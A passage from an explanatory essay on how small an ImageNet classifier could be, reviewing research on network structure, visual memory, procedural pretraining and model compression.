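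Lin and colleagues trace that structure to physics, partly to locality (things directly affect only what is near them) and symmetry (the same rule holds in different places). They illustrate both with a sound recording, a series of n air pressures. Suppose a formula containing only single pressures, squares and products of two pressures determines how probable each recording is. It has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for a thousand measurements. If only neighbouring measurements interact, they put the number at 2n, or 2,000. If the rule is also the same at every moment, three coefficients are enough. Convolution builds both assumptions into a network for images.

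Pictures also come about in steps. In a toy example, one bit determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog, which sets the odds for its colouring, body shape and posture. A program then draws the animal, moves and resizes it, and adds a background. Each step can be easy to describe even though the pictures vary greatly. Lin and colleagues prove that a classifier can undo such steps one at a time, in reverse order, without losing any of the information the picture still contains about the animal.

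Networks with many layers suit this kind of problem and can be far smaller than shallow ones. To multiply 20 numbers, a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million. A deeper network can multiply two numbers at a time using four neurons, so it needs about 76 neurons for the 19 multiplications. Someone who knew only single-layer networks might have concluded that multiplying 20 numbers inherently takes a lot of memory. A CNN could likewise use far more memory than recognising cats requires. But Lin and colleagues' proof is about multiplication, and they have no equivalent for recognising cats.

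Their argument explains why a cat recogniser doesn't have to be astronomically large. They estimate that a network needs roughly 256 × 1,000,000 numbers, times some constant, instead of 256^1,000,000. Ignoring the constant, that is 256 million, more than the number of weights in VGG-16. So the argument helps to explain why a hundred megabytes can be enough, but leaves open whether one megabyte could be.

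Lin and colleagues come closest to the post's question when they imagine asking a group of artists to "draw a cute kitten". The instruction is very short, but the drawings would vary widely. They acknowledge that the artists already know things about cats, and call this knowledge "modest in size" without giving a figure. But the post's author believes that this same knowledge is large.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They call the cat-or-dog example deliberately contrived, and say it makes no sense to speak of symmetries in a variable such as "cat". They also warn that a simple process can look complicated to someone who sees only part of it. A photograph, for example, records brightness but not the separate contributions of the fur, the lighting and the cat's shape to that brightness.

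A short description may also be impossible to use. Lin and colleagues say that the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics determine the probabilities of all pictures of galaxies, but nobody could recognise a galaxy by simulating the universe from those parameters.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that networks succeed because of how images are structured, but doubt that they learn simple functions. Relations between pairs of pixels are a good guide to which pixels belong to the same object, because pixels of similar brightness often do. They argue that telling a cat from a dog requires relations among three, four or many more pixels at once. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels and 21 trillion triples. A classifier can't store a number for every triple, so it has to find the few that matter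 or a rule that covers many of them.

They allow that the useful relations may be too complex and irregular to match any category people would recognise. If so, nobody is likely to write down a simple core by hand. Their argument bears less on memory, because they don't estimate how much such relations take. They also describe regularities common to very different image collections, such as statistics that look the same at any magnification. A classifier needs to learn these only once for all its categories.

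### Why a large network may hold a small answer

Larger networks usually classify better, but this may not mean that recognition takes a lot of knowledge. In an online discussion about neural networks, one participant claimed that picking out the features of the world is complex in a way that no trick can remove. Another replied that the success of large networks fits the opposite view at least as well, because a larger network gives training more places to look and so a better chance of finding a simple answer. That answer may be small however large the search was. The reply also cited the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a trained network contains a much sparser one that performs just as well.

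The idea owes a lot to Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains it with an example from curve fitting. Suppose that a few points lie on a straight line, and a program fits them with a polynomial of degree 15, which has 16 coefficients. Countless curves of this kind pass through all the points, and many of them swing wildly in between. Now add a penalty to the fitting error:

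penalty = Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it multiplies x and 32,768 when it multiplies x¹⁵. The penalty therefore favours the straight line, which needs only two of the 16 coefficients, but the program can still use the others when the data require a complicated curve. In Wilson's tests, the penalised polynomial matched or beat both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15, on easy and hard problems and for every amount of data.

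Judging the answer's size by the number of coefficients available would overestimate it eightfold. The same mistake is possible with a CNN, so the millions of weights it has during training don't prove that the finished classifier needs them all.

Wilson thinks that making a network larger has an effect similar to the penalty. Some solutions are "flat", meaning that their weights can change a lot before the error rises much. Flat solutions are easier to find because they cover more of the space of possible weights, and they take fewer digits to store because the weights don't have to be exact. Wilson argues that flat solutions fill a larger share of that space as a network grows. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the training data, and these networks handled new data about as well as ones trained in the usual way. He says it is still an open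 question why larger networks favour simple solutions.

A big network can also learn a short rule that nobody built into it. CNNs are designed to treat all positions in a picture alike. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which don't have this rule built in, can follow it even more closely than CNNs do after training. Many separate weights in such a network may encode one simple rule.

Wilson goes further and claims that networks with more weights can take less memory to store after training than networks with fewer. Part of his evidence comes from *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), in which Maddox, Benton and Wilson estimated how many directions in the space of weights the training data determine. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ is large if the error rises steeply in that direction and α is a constant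 that sets what counts as steep. With α at 1, three directions with λ of 100, 1 and 0.01 add up to about 1.5. As they widened a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories, its effective dimensionality first rose and then fell.

A sceptic in the online discussion pointed out that the calculation used only about 100 of the steepest directions, in networks with 100,000 to 1.6 million weights. The sceptic doubted that so few could be enough to sort pictures into a hundred categories. The objection is serious, because many shallow directions could together add a lot to the effective dimensionality. Effective dimensionality also isn't a measure of memory in bytes.

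*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured the compressed size of large networks directly, and found that they shrink much further than researchers had realised. It used these sizes to prove upper limits on how often a network will misclassify new pictures. The limit is lower if the compressed network is smaller and makes fewer mistakes in training. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the limit was 58.2 per cent.

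For ImageNet, the guarantee was only that the error rate would be at most 93.5 per cent, against 99.9 per cent for random guessing. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) had proved the first limit of this kind, 96.5 per cent, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They also found that networks take more bits to describe if they overfit more, which means learning quirks of the training pictures that don't carry over to new ones.

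These guarantees are of little use for judging the hundredfold claim. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, the simplest version of the formula gives no guarantee for a network larger than about 460 kilobytes. A ResNet-50 cut to one hundredth of its size would take up about a megabyte, so it would have no guarantee even if it had lost no accuracy.

A preference for simple functions also doesn't mean that every problem has a simple solution. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that even a modest weakening of this preference can badly damage a network's performance, but also says that too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find. Telling a tabby from a tiger cat may well require a complicated function, even if training avoids needless complexity.

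The sceptic in the online discussion also made the broader objection that if large networks contained small solutions, people should be able to compress them drastically, and the largest ones most of all. Well-trained language models don't seem to shrink like this without getting noticeably worse. The sceptic's explanation was that there is always more to learn about text. Once a network has learned one useful pattern, it uses its spare weights for the next, and if it runs out of patterns it can memorise facts.

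An image classifier with a thousand fixed categories may run out of useful things to learn much sooner. ConvNeXt-Base has 60 million more weights than ConvNeXt-Tiny but is only 1.6 percentage points more accurate.

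## The case for a short procedure with bulky contents

An image classifier may need both a simple algorithm and a large store of knowledge. The commenter who wondered whether vision's rules of thumb take up megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes also cautioned that a simple learning algorithm can pick up very complicated rules from its data. This commenter thought nobody could write a vision program in a hundred lines without machine learning, but expected the learning algorithm behind general intelligence to be fairly simple.

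In the other discussion, the participant who doubted that hundreds of lines could cover tens of thousands of categories described the same arrangement in more detail. People write and can read the learning code, the code that uses what has been learned, and the storage format. Only the stored contents, which in a CNN are the weights, are hard to read.

This describes CNNs accurately, but it doesn't settle the hundredfold claim, which depends on how large the contents need to be. EfficientNet-B0 classifies ImageNet-1K images with 21 MB of weights, so the contents don't need to take up gigabytes. We don't yet know whether they could fit into a few hundred kilobytes.

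The boundary between procedure and contents can also move, as it did with convolution. Researchers have since tried to separate the two more completely by storing knowledge of real objects in a database and by training networks on images that short programs generate.

### Recognising a cat by looking it up

Nearest-neighbour classification has one of the shortest procedures of any classifier:

1. A trained network, called an encoder, turns each labelled photograph into a list of numbers. It gives similar lists to photographs with similar features.
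2. The program stores each list with its label. This database is the visual memory.
3. When a new photograph arrives, the encoder turns it into a list too, and the program finds the k closest lists in the memory.
4. These k neighbours vote on the category.

To add a category, one only has to add labelled examples.

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues tested this method with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images in the memory. Their main encoders were DINOv2 models, which are vision transformers trained on unlabelled photographs. They measured closeness by the angle between two lists, and gave the neighbour at rank i a vote of 1/(2 + i). Suppose the two nearest neighbours of a photograph are tiger cats and the next three are tabbies. The tiger cats get 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 and the tabbies get 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.51, so the answer is "tiger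 cat", although a simple majority vote would have given "tabby".

With the largest encoder, which has 300 million weights, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour was 81.1 per cent accurate. The weighted vote was 83.6 per cent accurate, which is close to ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy. With the smallest encoder, which has 21 million weights, the vote was 79.1 per cent accurate.

The stored lists take up a lot of memory. The smallest encoder produces 384 numbers per image. At 2 bytes per number, 1.28 million lists take up 984 MB, which is more than any of the CNNs listed earlier, even with the CNNs' weights stored at 32 bits each. But a better encoder needs fewer examples. Geirhos and colleagues report that their three DINOv2 encoders perform about equally well with 1.28 million, 150,000 and 70,000 stored images respectively. The sizes below are calculated from those figures, at 2 bytes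 per number and with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per image.

| Encoder | Images in memory | Encoder size | Memory size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million weights | 1,280,000 | 42 MB | 984 MB | 1,026 MB |
| 86 million weights | 150,000 | 172 MB | 230 MB | 402 MB |
| 300 million weights | 70,000 | 600 MB | 143 MB | 743 MB |

Even the smallest total is seven times the size of ConvNeXt-Tiny at 16 bits per weight, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is more accurate.

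In one test, pruning the memory helped little. Geirhos and colleagues removed the 26,257 stored images that had each contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions on the training set. Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 83.7 per cent, and the memory shrank by only 2 per cent. They were trying to improve accuracy rather than save space, so the result does not show how far a memory can be pruned. They also fitted a curve to the error rate for memories of up to a billion images labelled by another network. For the largest encoder, the curve implies that cutting a memory of a million images to a tenth adds about four percentage points of error, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about 20.

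A thousandth of the memory holds about one photograph per category, and with only those examples the largest encoder was still 59 per cent accurate. The examples take up about 2 MB, compared with 600 MB for the encoder, so the encoder must already contain a great deal of information about what photographs of the same kind of thing have in common. One photograph of a tabby can represent all tabbies only if the encoder produces similar lists of numbers for them.

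A linear classifier is a much more compact way to use the labelled photographs, because it works like the final layer of a CNN and doesn't store any examples. On the largest encoder's features it was 86.3 per cent accurate, which beats the vote. So the examples take up a gigabyte mainly because nobody has summarised them, and a classifier needs to keep far less.

Geirhos and colleagues beat the linear classifier by giving the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles text and images. This raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for Gemini alone. But a fair count of the method's stored size would have to include Gemini.

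They leave open whether a smaller encoder could do well if it were trained to rely on a large memory. In their own system, both the encoder and the memory contain knowledge of real objects, because the encoder was also trained on photographs.

### Training an encoder without photographs

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, trained the encoder, a small vision transformer, without any photographs. They used only procedural data, in this case abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs called shaders. They then gave the encoder a memory of labelled photographs and tested it without further training, so any knowledge of what real objects look like had to come from the memory.

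Their best recipe starts with three shader images. A program groups the pixels of the first image by colour and uses the groups as a mask for mixing the other two, which produces irregular shapes with varied textures. The program then blends several of these images, because networks trained on unblended ones tend to learn shortcuts that don't carry over to other images.

The encoder learned by DINO, which trains a network to give similar lists of numbers to a small part of an image and a larger view of it. A network trained this way on photographs learns that the parts of a real object go together, but one trained on shader images can learn this only about the parts of abstract shapes.

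Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different images. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The last three columns show results on tests with 102 kinds of flower, 200 species of bird (the CUB data set) and 101 dishes.

| Source of the features | ImageNet-1K | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% |
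| Trained on Places photographs | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% |
| Trained on the best procedural data | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% |
| Trained on plain shader images | 30.7% | 66.2% | 15.6% | 38.1% |
| SIFT, designed by hand | 3.1% | – | – | – |
| Untrained network | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

An encoder that had learned nothing from photographs scored a remarkable 37.9 per cent on ImageNet-1K. The low scores for SIFT and the untrained network show that the memory can't achieve this by itself. A network can therefore learn from short programs much of what it needs to compare pictures.

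The procedural encoder beat the Places encoder by 16 percentage points on flowers and 8 on birds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places encoder uses some of its capacity for associations between things found in scenes, which don't help with flowers. An encoder can learn from abstract patterns to compare colour, texture and shape, which do help. Another test compared the encoders with people's judgements of which of two pictures looked more like a third. The best procedural encoder matched those judgements 82.4 per cent of the time and the Places encoder 83.3 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

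The procedural encoders' characteristic mistake is not representing the parts of one object as belonging together. A procedural encoder gives different features to the centre and the spokes of a bicycle wheel, while an encoder trained on photographs gives them similar ones. In a picture of weighing scales, a procedural encoder separated the metal body, the face of the dial and the dial's hand, and the nearest neighbour it found had regions that looked similar but belonged to the wrong category. With a tabby, the equivalent mistake would be to match the striped flank to another striped object without connecting it to the head.

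This is a more specific version of the claim that recognising a cat takes a lot of knowledge. It suggests that the programs can teach a network to see fur, stripes and curved outlines, but that the network has to learn from photographs that cats combine these features. The experiment doesn't measure how many bytes that knowledge takes, but the encoder trained on ImageNet holds it in the same number of weights as the procedural encoder has.

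Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put the storage needed for the ImageNet memory at about 2 gigabytes, at 4 bytes per number. This is roughly a thousand times what a linear classifier needs, but they argue that disk space is cheap compared with the cost of retraining. The trade is sensible for their purpose, which was to make photographs easy to add and delete, but it increases storage, while the hundredfold claim requires reducing it.

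They also tried a linear classifier on the procedural features, which reached 47.3 per cent accuracy, nine points higher than with the memory. The classifier has about 385,000 weights and biases, which take up 0.8 MB at 2 bytes each. The encoder takes up roughly 42 MB, so the total is about 43 MB. The same classifier reached 59.6 per cent on the Places features and 73.6 per cent on the ImageNet features. So the best procedural system is still less accurate than AlexNet, but much smaller.

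The gap might narrow with more work. The training settings were the ones that worked best for ImageNet photographs, and larger procedural encoders did better than small ones, though they also take more memory.

### Fractals

If short programs can teach a network to compare pictures, how short can they be? Earlier work used fractals, shapes that repeat their structure at smaller scales. In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) trained CNNs on a database of fractals before training them on photographs. In some tests, but not all, these networks did better than ones first trained on ImageNet or Places.

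A program draws each fractal by moving a point around a plane. At every step it picks one of a few rules at random, and the rule turns, stretches and shifts the point's position. Each rule has six numbers, so a fractal with four rules needs 24 numbers and four probabilities, or 112 bytes at 32 bits each. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) explains that the network has to identify which settings of the formula produced the image, so the program supplies the labels and nobody has to add them by hand.

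In *Scaling Backwards*, Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024) reduced the database to a single fractal. They made 1,000 versions of it by very slightly changing the numbers in its rules, and trained a vision transformer to tell the versions apart. People can't see most of the differences. After further training on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the network reached 84.2 per cent accuracy. It reached 64.2 per cent without the fractal training, and 85.5 per cent when labelled ImageNet photographs were used instead of the fractal.

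The shape of the fractal matters. When Nakamura and colleagues used an image of random noise instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1 or 2 per cent, far worse than with no preparation. The method also worked without a fractal. When they reduced single photographs to outlines and trained networks to recognise slight distortions of them, accuracy was about 82 per cent. The benefit seems to come from practice in following outlines and noticing small changes in their geometry.

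A larger transformer, with about 86 million weights, reached 82.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1K after pre-training on 21,000 versions of the fractal. The same network reached 81.8 per cent after pre-training on 14 million photographs, and 79.8 per cent with no pre-training.

This result is better evidence that the 14 million extra photographs added little than that a classifier needs to know little. After the fractal, the network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, which could change every weight. It would have reached 79.8 per cent without the fractal, which added 2.3 points. Nakamura and colleagues raise the possibility that this kind of preparation mostly gives the weights a better starting point, instead of teaching useful visual concepts.

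### A single photograph

Another experiment shows more directly which layers can learn from so little data. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained AlexNet's convolutional layers on more than a million images, all made by cropping, enlarging, rotating and recolouring a single photograph. One of their training methods, DeepCluster, needs no labels. It repeatedly groups the images by similarity and trains the network to predict each image's group.

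They then left the layers fixed and trained a linear classifier on the output of each one, using the labelled ImageNet photographs. Each classifier's accuracy shows how useful that layer's features are.

| Training images for the layers | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million labelled photographs | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| 1.28 million photographs, no labels | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
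| One photograph, no labels | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

Training the first layer on one photograph worked as well as training it on a million. In the second layer, one photograph worked nearly as well as a million unlabelled photographs but gave a score five points lower than a million labelled ones. By the fifth layer, one photograph was much less useful, and even training on a million unlabelled photographs gave a score 20 points lower than training on labelled ones. Asano and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold limited information about what photographs look like, and that a network can learn it from distorted copies of a single image.

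These layers detect edges, blobs of colour and simple textures, and they have few weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 points in three colours, or 34,848 weights, and its first two layers together hold at most about 1 per cent of the network's weights. Even if those weights took up no memory, AlexNet would be almost as large.

The layers of a vision transformer are more equal in size. Nakamura and colleagues found that the first three of a small transformer's twelve layers were more useful for CIFAR-100 after training on the fractal than after training on ImageNet, and they suggest that these layers could then stay fixed. The other three quarters of the network would still have to learn from photographs.

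### Brackets instead of pictures

The later layers can also benefit from simple data, and the data don't have to be pictures. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, prepared vision transformers with sequences of brackets. The sequences used 64 kinds of bracket, which closed in the right order, as in ([]){}. The program hid half of the closing brackets, and the network had to fill them in by keeping track of which brackets were still open.

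This warm-up used 1 per cent as many examples as the ImageNet training that followed. It raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. A warm-up on the same number of fractals reached 78.1 per cent. With the brackets, the network could also match its original accuracy after 28 per cent fewer training steps on photographs. (The saving of 108 million images counts repeated showings of the same photographs.)

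Shinnick and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to find out why this works. The normal warm-up raised accuracy from 68.5 to 72.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent when they shuffled the brackets in each sequence, and to 66.4 per cent when they used sequences that repeated themselves, so the benefit came from the nesting. They also kept only some of the warmed-up layers and started the rest from random weights. Keeping the last four layers gave almost the whole benefit, at 71.7 per cent, while keeping the first four gave 68.9 per cent.

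This is the opposite of what happened with the single photograph. A network can't learn anything about edges from the brackets, but it may learn to relate things that are far apart and nested inside one another, which could help it combine parts into objects. Shinnick and colleagues don't know why the late layers benefit most, and they tested this only on small pictures.

Shinnick and colleagues point out that the warmed-up weights must have a short description, because the program that generates the brackets is only a few lines long. One could store the code and repeat the warm-up whenever the weights are needed, though this would take longer, and they hope that someone will find a formula that gives the weights directly. But the short description covers only the weights before the network trains on photographs. The ImageNet training then adjusts about 86 million of them, and the bracket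 program can't reproduce those changes.

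## How far trained classifiers have been shrunk

The hundredfold claim depends on how little memory a CNN's weights can take up. By one measure, engineers met it in 2016. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes a CNN that matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-1K with 0.47 MB of weights instead of 240 MB, a 510-fold saving. A design with fewer weights gave a factor of 50, and compressing the trained weights gave another factor of 10.

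### How half a megabyte matched AlexNet

Before SqueezeNet, Song Han and others had shrunk AlexNet itself 35-fold with a method called Deep Compression, which combines three techniques that engineers still use.

Pruning removes weights that matter little. It sets every weight close to zero to exactly zero, then trains the remaining weights further to make up for the loss. With a threshold of 0.1, the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.02, −0.6, 0.07 and 0.3 become 0.8, 0, 0, −0.6, 0 and 0.3. The file then has to record the positions of the remaining weights, for example by storing how many zeros come before each one. If 100,000 of a million 32-bit weights remain and each needs 4 extra bits for its position, the file shrinks from 4 MB to 0.45 MB. Pruning alone reduced AlexNet from 240 MB to 27 MB with no loss of accuracy.

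Deep Compression quantises the remaining weights by replacing each one with the nearest value in a short list, called a codebook. If the list is −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a weight of 0.53 becomes 0.6, and 2 bits are enough to record which value each weight takes.

Entropy coding gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. Suppose 70 per cent of the weights have one value, and three other values account for 10 per cent each. Codes of equal length take 2 bits per weight, but the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.5 bits on average. The theoretical minimum is 1.36 bits, and *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding* (2025) notes that practical methods can get very close to such limits. Entropy coding does not affect accuracy, because the program recovers exactly the same weights.

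Together, the three techniques reduced AlexNet to 6.9 MB. SqueezeNet took up only 4.8 MB before any compression, because its architecture has far fewer weights. Each of its modules uses 1 by 1 filters to squeeze many channels into a few, then expands them with a mixture of 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 filters. The first module takes in 96 channels, squeezes them to 16 and outputs 128. It has 11,920 weights and biases, while an ordinary 3 by 3 layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 110,720.

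SqueezeNet has 1,248,424 weights and biases. Pruning left 421,098 of them, which take up 316 kilobytes at 6 bits each. The positions of the weights that were kept probably account for most of the rest of the compressed model's size.

Iandola and colleagues also tried adding some modules' inputs to their outputs, as ConvNeXt's blocks do. This took no extra weights but raised top-1 accuracy from 57.5 to 60.4 per cent. So two networks of the same stored size can differ in accuracy because of how their layers connect.

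### ResNet-50 and one-bit weights

AlexNet's accuracy was easy to match with less memory, since the network was large and, by later standards, inaccurate. ResNet-50 scores about 76 per cent with 102 MB of weights. *And the Bit Goes Down* (2019) reports 76.12 per cent from a version that takes up 5.2 MB. The method replaces small blocks of weights, instead of single weights, with entries from a codebook of 256 typical blocks. Identifying an entry takes 8 bits, so a block of nine weights takes up 0.89 bits per weight. The compressed network had an advantage, because the network it was made from had learned from unlabelled photographs as well as labelled ones.

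Moderate quantisation may not reduce accuracy. *Precision Neural Network Quantization via Learnable Adaptive Modules* (2025) reports that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was 1.2 percentage points more accurate at 4 bits than at full precision, and no less accurate at 3 bits. The quantised networks started from the original's trained weights and were trained further, which may explain the gain.

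With one bit per weight, the losses are larger. Each weight becomes +a or −a, and many weights share the same a. For example, the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 have an average size of 0.45, so they become 0.45, −0.45, 0.45 and −0.45. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) cites two early one-bit versions of AlexNet that scored 41.8 and 44.2 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the original. Those versions also rounded the intermediate results to one bit, and networks that round only the weights do better. In *Extremely Low Bit Neural Network* (2017), ResNet-50 scored 68.7 per cent with one-bit weights, 72.5 per cent when weights could also be zero, and 75.3 per cent at full precision. However, *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one-bit networks performed poorly on ImageNet.

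A "one-bit" network may also take up more memory than one bit per weight. *Binary Event-Driven Spiking Transformer* (2025) reduces a vision model from 59.36 MB to 5.57 MB, only about a factor of ten, presumably because some parts keep more bits. Designers often leave the first and last layers at higher precision. In ResNet-50, the last layer alone takes up 8.2 MB at 32 bits, whereas the whole network would take up only 3.2 MB at one bit per weight.

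Networks can use even less than one bit per weight. A 3 by 3 filter of one-bit weights can have 2⁹, or 512, patterns. If a layer may use only 32 of these patterns, picking one takes 5 bits for nine weights, or 0.56 bits each. A network in *Sub-bit Neural Networks* (2021) that averaged 0.56 bits per weight scored about 60 per cent on ImageNet. *Tiled Bit Networks* (2024) reuses strings of bits within a network. This roughly halved the size of a one-bit ImageNet network, with a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and cut networks for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 to a quarter of their size with no loss.

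### Starting from a large network

One could also train a small network from scratch, and distillation improves the result by using a large network as a teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a score of 5 for tabby, 4 for tiger cat, 2 for Egyptian cat and −3 for coffee mug. The standard formula raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving probabilities of 70.5, 25.9, 3.5 and 0.02 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 first makes the probabilities more even, at 54, 33, 12 and 1 per cent. The small network then trains to reproduce these more even probabilities.

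The photograph is labelled only "tabby", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this tabby looks much more like a tiger cat than a mug. The engineer chooses the small network's size in advance, and that determines how much memory is saved. Distillation only makes a network of that size more accurate.

Compressing a large network often gives a better result than training a small one on labels alone. *Structured Multi-Hashing for Model Compression* (2019) describes a way to compute all of a network's weights from a much smaller set of stored numbers. EfficientNet-B6, a larger relative of EfficientNet-B0, scored 80.1 per cent when compressed to as many stored numbers as B0, which scored 76.4 per cent. The compressed B6 needs far more computation than B0, so it saves storage but runs more slowly. This fits the suggestion that a large network makes a compact solution easier to find.

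*Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression* (2020) reports one of the best combinations of size and accuracy. It shrank EfficientNet-B3 from 46.7 MB to 3.3 MB, while accuracy fell from 80 to 78.5 per cent. *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise* (2021) reported 76.8 per cent for the same network at 5.7 MB, so the compression method matters a great deal.

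### Using the same weights in every layer

A vision transformer normally consists of a stack of blocks with the same structure but different weights. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) replaced the stack with one block that runs repeatedly on its own output. They trained these networks from scratch on ImageNet-1K, with the same settings as ordinary transformers.

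| Numbers per position | Weights, separate blocks | Accuracy | Weights, one repeated block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 22.0 million | 78.2% | 2.5 million | 68.1% |
| 768 | 86.6 million | 78.9% | 8.6 million | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 304.3 million | 80.8% | 14.6 million | 80.5% |

Using one repeated block in place of separate ones cut the largest network's weights by 95 per cent and its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Computation stayed the same, because the repeated block runs as many times as there were blocks in the original.

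The repeated block behaves differently at different steps. In the middle-sized network, some of the block's attention (the part that relates positions to one another) begins to focus on the object about halfway through. Accuracy is low for the first six steps and rises sharply afterwards. Byra and colleagues also generated pictures that made particular neurons respond strongly. The same neuron responded to simple textures in early steps and to more structured patterns in later ones.

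This is evidence against the idea that a network's features are separate pieces of information, each with its own share of the memory. The same weights can help to detect a texture at one step and something more complex at another. But the middle-sized network with one block still has more weights than EfficientNet-B0, which scores about the same, so much of what Byra and colleagues removed was probably redundancy that a well-designed CNN doesn't have.

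Sharing weights reduces accuracy more in a network that is already compact. EfficientNet-B0's largest stage has four blocks. In *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones*, Schroeder (2026) made the fourth block use the second one's weights, which removed 10.9 per cent of the network's weights. After one more pass through the training photographs, the network scored 70.92 per cent, compared with 72.76 per cent for an unshared network given the same extra training. Sharing weights among all the repeated blocks in each of three stages removed 27.6 per cent of the weights and gave a score of 66.10 per cent.

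Schroeder ran each experiment only once, and longer training might recover more of the loss. His networks score below the published 77.7 per cent because he used a shorter training schedule. He also tried averaging the blocks' weights, which left accuracy at 17 per cent. Two blocks may do similar work but keep their features in a different order, so averaging their weights combines unrelated features.

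### Fitting a microcontroller

Microcontrollers, the cheap chips that run devices such as doorbells and thermostats, have the strictest memory limits. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) puts these at about 2 MB of flash memory, which holds the weights, and 512 KB of SRAM, which holds the intermediate results. To save SRAM, engineers give networks on these chips smaller images, from 48 by 48 to 176 by 176 pixels. The smallest has less than 5 per cent as many pixels as the usual ImageNet input.

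The best-known system for such chips is MCUNet, introduced in 2020. Its designers searched for a network and the software to run it at the same time, so that neither would waste memory. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) gives MCUNet's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as 70.7 per cent, close to VGG-16's.

In *STResNet & STYOLO*, Sah and Kumar (2026) describe a more recent family of networks from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. They start from ResNet-18 and split each large layer into three smaller ones. The first reduces the N input channels to R, the second applies k by k filters to those R channels, and the third expands them to M output channels. Together, the three layers have NR + R²k² + RM weights. With 256 channels in and out, 3 by 3 filters and R at 48, that is 45,312 weights, compared with 589,824 in the original layer.

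A smaller R saves more memory but changes the layer's output more. Sah and Kumar measure this change for many values of R in every layer. A program then chooses the combination of values that should do the least damage while letting the network fit in the chip's flash memory.

The STResNets score 71.6 per cent with 3.99 million weights, 70.0 per cent with 3.0 million, 66.7 per cent with 1.5 million and 58.8 per cent with under a million. *CompressNAS* (2025), which describes the same family, reports that MobileNetV2, a phone network from 2018, is slightly more accurate than the largest STResNet. One of the smallest, STResNet-nano, is slightly less accurate than the original SqueezeNet, which was almost ten years old by then. STResNets use only standard convolutions because these run well on simple chips, and this may limit their accuracy.

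### The choice of baseline

The table below collects these results. The one-bit ResNet-50's size assumes that every weight takes one bit. For the 2026 networks, the sizes are calculated at 8 bits per weight, and the accuracies are from before quantisation. The MobileNetV2 figure, cited in *And the Bit Goes Down*, comes from HAQ, a method that gives different layers different numbers of bits.

| Period | Network | Stored size | Top-1 accuracy |
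|---|---|---|---|
| History, 2012 | AlexNet | 240 MB | 57.2% |
| History, 2015 | AlexNet with Deep Compression | 6.9 MB | 57.2% |
| History, 2016 | SqueezeNet with Deep Compression | 0.47 MB | 57.5% |
| History, 2017 | ResNet-50, one-bit weights | 3.2 MB | 68.7% |
| History, 2018 | MobileNetV2 with HAQ | about 1 MB | 70.9% |
| History, 2019 | ResNet-50, codebook of blocks | 5.2 MB | 76.1% |
| History, 2020 | EfficientNet-B3 with quantisation noise | 3.3 MB | 78.5% |
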